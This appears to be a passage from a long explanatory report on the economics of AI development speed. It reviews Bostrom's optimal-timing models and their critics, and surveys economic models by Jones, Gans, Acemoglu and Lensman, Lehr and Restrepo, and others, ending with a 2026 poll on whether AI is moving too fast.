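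(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years for the longest wait here, but this is a misprint.)

Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, halving it takes 69 years, by which time most people alive today will be dead. If it falls by 99% a year, almost all of it is gone within a year, and waiting longer reduces it very little. The longest waits are justified when progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to finish within people's lifetimes.

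Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. Gan sets the risk at 75% and supposes that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of it. With those inputs, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of roughly three to four years, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### A death rate three times too high

Bostrom's model overstates how deadly waiting is. To get a life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate, he has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is 0.77%, according to *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, INED. At 2.5%, about 570,000 people would die every day instead of 174,000. The model spreads deaths evenly over everyone's remaining life, but most people die in old age, and half the world's people are younger than about 31.

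The formula for when to stop waiting compares only the harms and benefits of waiting a little longer, so *m*₀ should be the death rate at that time. With a death rate of 0.77%, the best time to launch in the example is after roughly 20 years instead of 9.4, when the risk has fallen to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older, so the best wait is between 9.4 and roughly 20 years.

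At the actual death rate, 0.77% of people would die during a one-year delay and lose their chance of a much longer life. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the delay is still worth it for people alive today if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is already high. That is a small reduction, even though the model assumes that ageing ends on the day of the launch. Someone who thinks the total risk is 1% would doubt that a year of research could lower it that much, but someone who thinks it is 20% might easily believe so.

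### Impatience and a better life

The 97% threshold also assumes that a year of life in the 3300s counts as much as a year now. If people discount later years at 3%, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as valuable. When the choice is between now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

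The table shows how this and other changes affect the example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The death rate is still Bostrom's 2.5%.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3%, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
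| 3%, life is twice as good, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 21% |

The prospect of a better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but once that life is good enough, improving it further hardly changes the best time to launch, because people mainly want the best chance of living to enjoy it. In this example, it would be best to wait about 3.6 years even if life after launch were infinitely good.

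Discounting normally favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting favours speed, because impatient people want the improvement soon. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the threshold for justifying a one-year slowdown rises from 0.7 percentage points to about 2.2.

### A short pause just before launch

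In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's more detailed model has a first phase, in which companies are still developing superintelligence, and a second, in which they have it but have not deployed it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers could study the actual system, restrict what it does and use it to help with their work. This burst might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, and then much slower progress as the easier problems run out.

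In this model it is often best to pause for a few months or years in the second phase. In many cases it is also best to move quickly through the first. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

Testing a system can work better than pausing for a fixed time. Bostrom models a decision-maker who does not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and who tests the system as it becomes safer. A riskier system is more likely to fail the tests. Under the best policy, the decision-maker usually launches within a year or two if the system passes and waits longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if companies and governments are willing to wait when the results are bad.

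Amodei's pacing would slow AI during the first phase, when Bostrom's model gives less reason to do so. But if Amodei is right that today's models are good material for safety research, some of the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects later is possible now. A late pause also delays benefits more than an early one, because the company has less time to catch up. A month's pause just before launch therefore has to improve safety considerably more than an early one to be the better choice. Bostrom expects it would, but he is guessing about systems that nobody has built yet.

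He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, or build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the rules. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. Or a temporary pause might become permanent, because the people in charge would find a reason to extend it at every deadline. He is least worried about pauses in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety work, because these end by themselves when a rival catches up.

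Bostrom does not present any of this as a recommendation. His models leave out many considerations, including the interests of future generations, and he warns readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

### If AI does not cure ageing

Bostrom answered many of his critics in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some found the 1,400-year life expectancy arbitrary. He agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The exact figure has little effect on the best time to launch. If people lived forever after a successful launch, the best wait in the example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

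Whether AI cures ageing at all matters far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best launch date under the formula would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%, which takes 19.5 years in the same example. This case deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because researchers may need several rounds of long experiments to understand ageing, even with very capable AI. But a ten-year wait between the launch and a cure would make almost no difference to the best launch date, because launching later would delay the cure too.

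People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people expect a treatment within five years that slows age-related decline by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and face no more risk of death than they now face in less than ten. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he admits it could change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. If narrow AI can extend lives, it would help patients directly and also make waiting for superintelligence less harmful.

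Several commenters proposed cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it works, a death during a pause might not be permanent. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone uses cryonics.

### Future people and the wishes of the living

All of Bostrom's models take the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, human extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die, but not because people who might have lived later would never be born. The impersonal view counts those possible people too, and can justify much longer delays.

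Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the narrower, person-affecting view a terrible basis for society's decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. He had already told another critic that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of it, so its implications are worth knowing.

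Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. It is hard to tell from this how much risk people would take with humanity's future in order to live longer themselves.

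A third commenter showed how much even a little concern for future people changes the results. When the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it is best for people alive today to launch after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of this for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,008. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with 18.6% at eight months. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

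Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already found a similar conflict. In its model, humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish people who wanted to survive should accept more. The people who decide when to launch may therefore prefer to do so earlier than is best for humanity, even if they judge the risk correctly.

Existing people also want things that years of life don't measure. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and their lives to take place in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world, since most people already don't understand most of the technology they use. He left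 the wish for humanity's survival for a future analysis of extinction risk. That leaves a large gap, because someone can want humanity to survive without having a view on how much possible people matter.

### Who takes the risk and who gets the extra years

Bostrom's averages hide large differences between people. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the same formula, someone in their late eighties with a 10% chance of dying each year would do best to launch within about four months, while a healthy 30-year-old would do best to wait more than 20 years. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that governments that give extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date than his other models suggest.

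Bostrom disagrees with people who think it is a tragedy to die young but not especially bad to die after 70. On their view, the young have the strongest claim, and they should want to wait. He bases his objection partly on a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. Offered excellent health in exchange for a shorter life, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a year in their present condition.

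He does not model the possibility that only some people would get the treatment. One commenter considered the case where only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the highest risk of death worth accepting, if the choice were between now and never, would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. That limit would be 25% if one person in a hundred got the treatment, and 77% if one in ten did. Even these figures may be too high, because in the one-in-ten case, nine people in ten would face a 77% risk of death with nothing to gain.

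Another dispute concerns footnote 21 of the paper, which lets readers interpret *P* as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter pointed out that the simplest model would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this abhorrent, but a 97% chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

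Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. He noted that some people object to unequal outcomes, not just unequal chances, which would count against killing 97% of people for certain. These answers are reasonable but rely on moral principles that his models leave out. Anyone who accepts these answers can't use the 97% figure as an argument for launching at such a risk.

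The models also leave out fates worse than death. They count any failed launch as the end of life, but another commenter feared that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Including such fates would lower the risk worth taking.

### Häggström on consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, credits Bostrom with shaping his own views on AI but finds the paper reckless. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because, if readers take the paper as a case for speed, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Kulveit had made a similar complaint on LessWrong, and Bostrom admitted that people might well misuse the paper that way, as they had misused much of his other work.

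Häggström doubts that most people want what the models assume. He expects that they would find it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Above all, he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers somewhat excessive.

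The paper leaves out consent, which is a serious omission if people treat the paper as a guide to policy. Unlike a patient who can refuse heart surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom partly answers this objection in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because a healthy majority could outvote dying people who might want to take the risk.

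Häggström also worried that the paper would encourage Amodei to race ahead. By September Amodei was instead asking the industry to slow down.

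## Reasons a slower pace could raise welfare

Slowing AI postpones its benefits, but it could also raise welfare. Researchers could use the time to lower the risk of catastrophe, governments could discover harmful uses before everyone depends on them, and workers who lose their jobs to AI could have more time to find new ones. Economists have modelled each of these gains, and others have replied that a faster pace would sometimes do more good.

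### How much risk extra income is worth

Bostrom's 2026 models weigh the risk of extinction mainly against longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with income. In his first model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a small chance that everyone dies. People decide how many years to use AI before they stop. Another year is worthwhile if

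δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. US agencies' usual figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, one more year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and adds 10%, so people should go on. At a risk of 2% it costs 12%, so they should stop at once.

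As people keep using AI they get richer, which raises *v*, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How long they should continue depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, people should then use AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

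The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On Jones's scale, death counts as 0 and a year of an average American's life today as 6. If γ is 2, a year with infinite wealth counts as only 7, and an improvement of one-sixth can't justify much risk of death. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

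Poor people should accept more risk for the same growth. If γ is 2, *v* is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. By the formula above, that person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that can do all human work. If well-being has a ceiling, a government acting on everyone's behalf would often prefer not to build such AI unless it could remove the risk of extinction.

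### Why longer lives justify more risk

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The second and third columns of the table show the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to adopt AI. The last two columns use the same formulas to show by how many percentage points a one-year wait would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile.

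| γ | Highest risk worth taking, faster growth only | The same, with longer lives | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year wait, faster growth only | The same, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so people can trade one directly for the other. If γ is 2, doubling life expectancy would justify a 26% risk of extinction even if AI didn't increase growth.

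A much smaller reduction in risk would justify a one-year wait, because it gives up only a year of the benefits. If AI doubles life expectancy and γ is 2, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points, about the same as in Bostrom's model with the actual death rate. The last two columns assume that the initial risk is small. If the risk is larger, a smaller reduction is enough, since the benefits are less certain to arrive. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% would have no reason to wait if AI will lengthen lives.

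Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until it can't be made any safer. An August 2025 correction to *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a blog post that extends his model to pauses, shows that a pause is best in some cases. Like Bostrom, Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

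### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with Covid-19. Americans faced about a 0.3% risk of death from the virus and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from the virus.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The amount worth spending also depends on how well the money works:

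safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on reducing it. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times yearly consumption, so a 1% risk gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending could remove up to half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. All of these figures leave out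 the welfare of future generations.

Slowing AI is another way to give up income for safety. In the 2030 scenarios, delaying all of AI's gains by one year would cost each American between $1,600 in the modest one and $32,000 in the extreme one. If avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least about 0.02 points in the modest scenario or 0.32 points in the extreme one. These thresholds count only income, and would be higher if AI also made people live much longer.

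### Ten million years for one percentage point

On the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the distant future, the case for safety can be far stronger. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. He did estimate that if humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion people from ever living, and this was his most cautious figure. But galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

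The same essay contains the starting point of his 2026 paper, that speed matters more on the person-affecting view.

The ten-million-year figure depends on humanity surviving for a very long time if it gets through the present danger. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad explains why high risk can weaken the argument. Suppose humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century. If it survived this century, it would last only about four more on average, so reducing the risk now by one percentage point would be worth about four years of delay. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires the danger to be mostly temporary.

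Jones also tested the effect of giving future people much more weight, supposing that AI would bring infinite wealth at once. With γ at 2, the extra weight lowered the highest risk worth taking from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the extra weight raised that limit from 30% to 91%, because birth rates in the model stay the same and longer lives mean many more people are alive in every later century. This result compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A delay of a few years gives up hardly any of those future lives, so the result does not contradict Bostrom.

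The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that faster progress has much lasting value in itself. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he considers what would happen if all progress moved forward by a year. If humanity still ended on the same date, people would skip a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the much higher standard of the distant future. But if the end also came a year earlier, they would skip this year and gain nothing. Since nobody knows whether faster progress would bring the end forward, Ord thinks the case for speeding up is weak. He would rather advance some kinds of progress ahead of others. Amodei's plan tries to do this by slowing the improvement of models while safety research continues.

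Economists usually avoid this problem by discounting the future, as in the simple formula for the cost of delay. Ord, as quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, calls this an argument from impatience, which favors having something good sooner "even if that means getting less of it".

### Getting through the dangerous period faster

Slower progress is not necessarily safer, because the world already contains nuclear weapons and laboratories that could create new diseases. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish "state risks", which last as long as technology stays at a certain level, from "transition risks", which people take once, when they develop a new technology.

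Faster progress reduces state risks in two ways. It shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. If the yearly risk is 0.2%, for example, the total risk is 18% over 100 years but 9.5% over 50. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more income for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as air pollution has in many countries, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. According to the newest abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

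The argument is weaker for transition risks, as *Book Review*, a critique of the paper, points out, because taking a dangerous step sooner doesn't make it safer. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that running risky experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If doing them faster makes each one more dangerous, the total risk rises.

Most of the risk from advanced AI comes from the transition to it, and Amodei favors pacing because he thinks a faster transition would be more dangerous. Delay would still prolong other dangers that AI might help remove. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The remaining 7 points or so amount to less than 0.1 points a year. A one-year delay would therefore lower the total risk if it reduced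 the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points, even if AI would have ended all the other dangers at once.

### Waiting to learn about harms

Most of AI's possible harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks or damage to children's education, would not kill everyone, but regulators might still want to wait until they know more about them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

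In the model, an industry should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × lasting loss.

Suppose there is a 20% probability (μ) that the technology is harmful, a 10% yearly rate (λ) at which the harm would appear if it is, and a 50% probability (η) that the industry can't switch back. To justify adoption, the first year's gain then has to exceed 1% of the lasting loss. If ten years pass without any sign of harm, μ falls to about 8%, and a gain of 0.4% of that loss is enough. The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt the technology first and the others later. Companies left to themselves may move too fast, because other people bear much of the damage.

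It may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because greater capabilities can do greater damage and waiting loses a smaller share of the benefits. If people discount the future at 5% a year and the technology improves by 2% a year, skipping its first year of use loses about 3% of its total value. If it improves by 4% a year, the loss is only about 1%. The loss is this small only if the technology keeps improving while people wait. Slowing AI development would also slow that improvement, so it would lose a larger share.

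### Learning by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harm as time passes, however little they use the technology, whereas Gans assumes that they learn by using it. If nobody uses AI, people can't find out whether it is harmful, so waiting achieves nothing.

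His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability μ, a larger damage *d*. Without any chance to learn, people should adopt it only if μ is below b/d. If using it for one period reveals the truth and they can then stop, they should adopt it whenever

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is how much the second period counts compared with the first. (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.) Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and β is 0.95. The highest acceptable probability of harm then rises from 33% to 49%, because one bad period is a fair price for finding out.

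The table shows how learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. Optimists are people who would adopt AI even without learning more, and pessimists are people who would not.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI later | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | adopt faster | optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, or as time passes | no change | optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

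Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and buildings, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A trial of a chatbot in one classroom can't show how a whole generation of students will study once everyone has one. Regulators can discover such harms only through wide use, preferably while it can still be reversed.

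Learning by use is a poor way to find out whether an AI will escape human control, since nobody could reverse the damage if it did. Gans is mainly concerned with ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Pacing could allow both learning by use and laboratory research, because people would go on using existing models while researchers studied the next ones. A ban on existing models would prevent learning by use.

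### Giving workers time to adjust

A new technology can eventually make everyone richer and still leave some workers poorer for decades. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study clerks, machine operators and other Americans in routine jobs, which computers and robots began to take over in the 1980s. By 2007, the wages of people who held these jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of similar workers in other jobs. They estimate that only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, it would take about 26 years for half of them to move.

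A dollar matters more to people whose income has just fallen than to people who are getting richer. A government can therefore raise total welfare by slowing automation at first, even though the economy produces slightly less. Workers then have time to save, retrain or retire before their wages fall.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on the new machines would have started at 7 to 16%, depending on how well workers could borrow and share risks. In the version with the lowest tax, the rate falls to 2.5% by 2010. If workers can save, the best policy delays the start of automation by four to five years. Without a tax, the affected workers lose 1 to 3% of their welfare and everyone else gains 8%. The tax raises the affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points.

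But slower technological progress is a poor substitute for the tax. Lehr and Restrepo also calculated that if the machines had improved at half the speed, without a tax, total welfare would have been 0.42% lower. If a government taxes a machine at 5%, the only firms that decide not to buy it are those that would have saved less than 5%, so little is lost. The other firms pay the tax, and the government can give the money to workers. If the machine is instead 5% less productive, every firm that uses it loses 5% and nobody receives any revenue.

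These results make a stronger case for adopting AI gradually than for slowing AI research. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in the model. Without a tax, slower progress can raise welfare if the technology advances quickly at first, incomes fall sharply and workers are slow to move. AI might meet these conditions better than the robots of the 1980s did. In the extreme scenario for 2030, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

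Direct payments to the workers who lose out would be better still, since they would not hold back anyone else, but governments have trouble identifying these workers. The United States has a programme for people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, but its payments rise by less than one cent for every dollar of pay that workers lose. A tax on the machines helps the affected workers without the government having to identify them, because it keeps up wages in the jobs that the machines threaten.

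### What Americans say about the speed of AI

Most Americans want a slower pace. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said it is developing too slowly.

The answers are useful evidence about what people want. Jones's results depend on how much risk people should take for a higher income, which is partly a matter of values that economists can't settle for everyone else. Many people also dislike rapid change or fear for their jobs, and that worry lowers their welfare even if they keep their jobs. If people should have a say in risks they can't avoid, as Häggström argues, a majority this large matters for that reason too.

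But people can misjudge what would make them better off. They can answer a question about speed without weighing what they would give up for a slower pace, such as income or getting a new medicine a year earlier. Someone who says "too fast" may be thinking of chatbots in schools, and might not support limits on training new models. Most respondents also have no special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is or how much a year of research would reduce the risk.

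The poll also leaves out most of the people a slowdown would affect. Americans are rich by world standards, and in Jones's model richer people should accept less risk in exchange for faster growth. A farmer in Malawi might reasonably prefer a faster pace, although he would share the risk of a catastrophe and might wait longer than Americans for the benefits.
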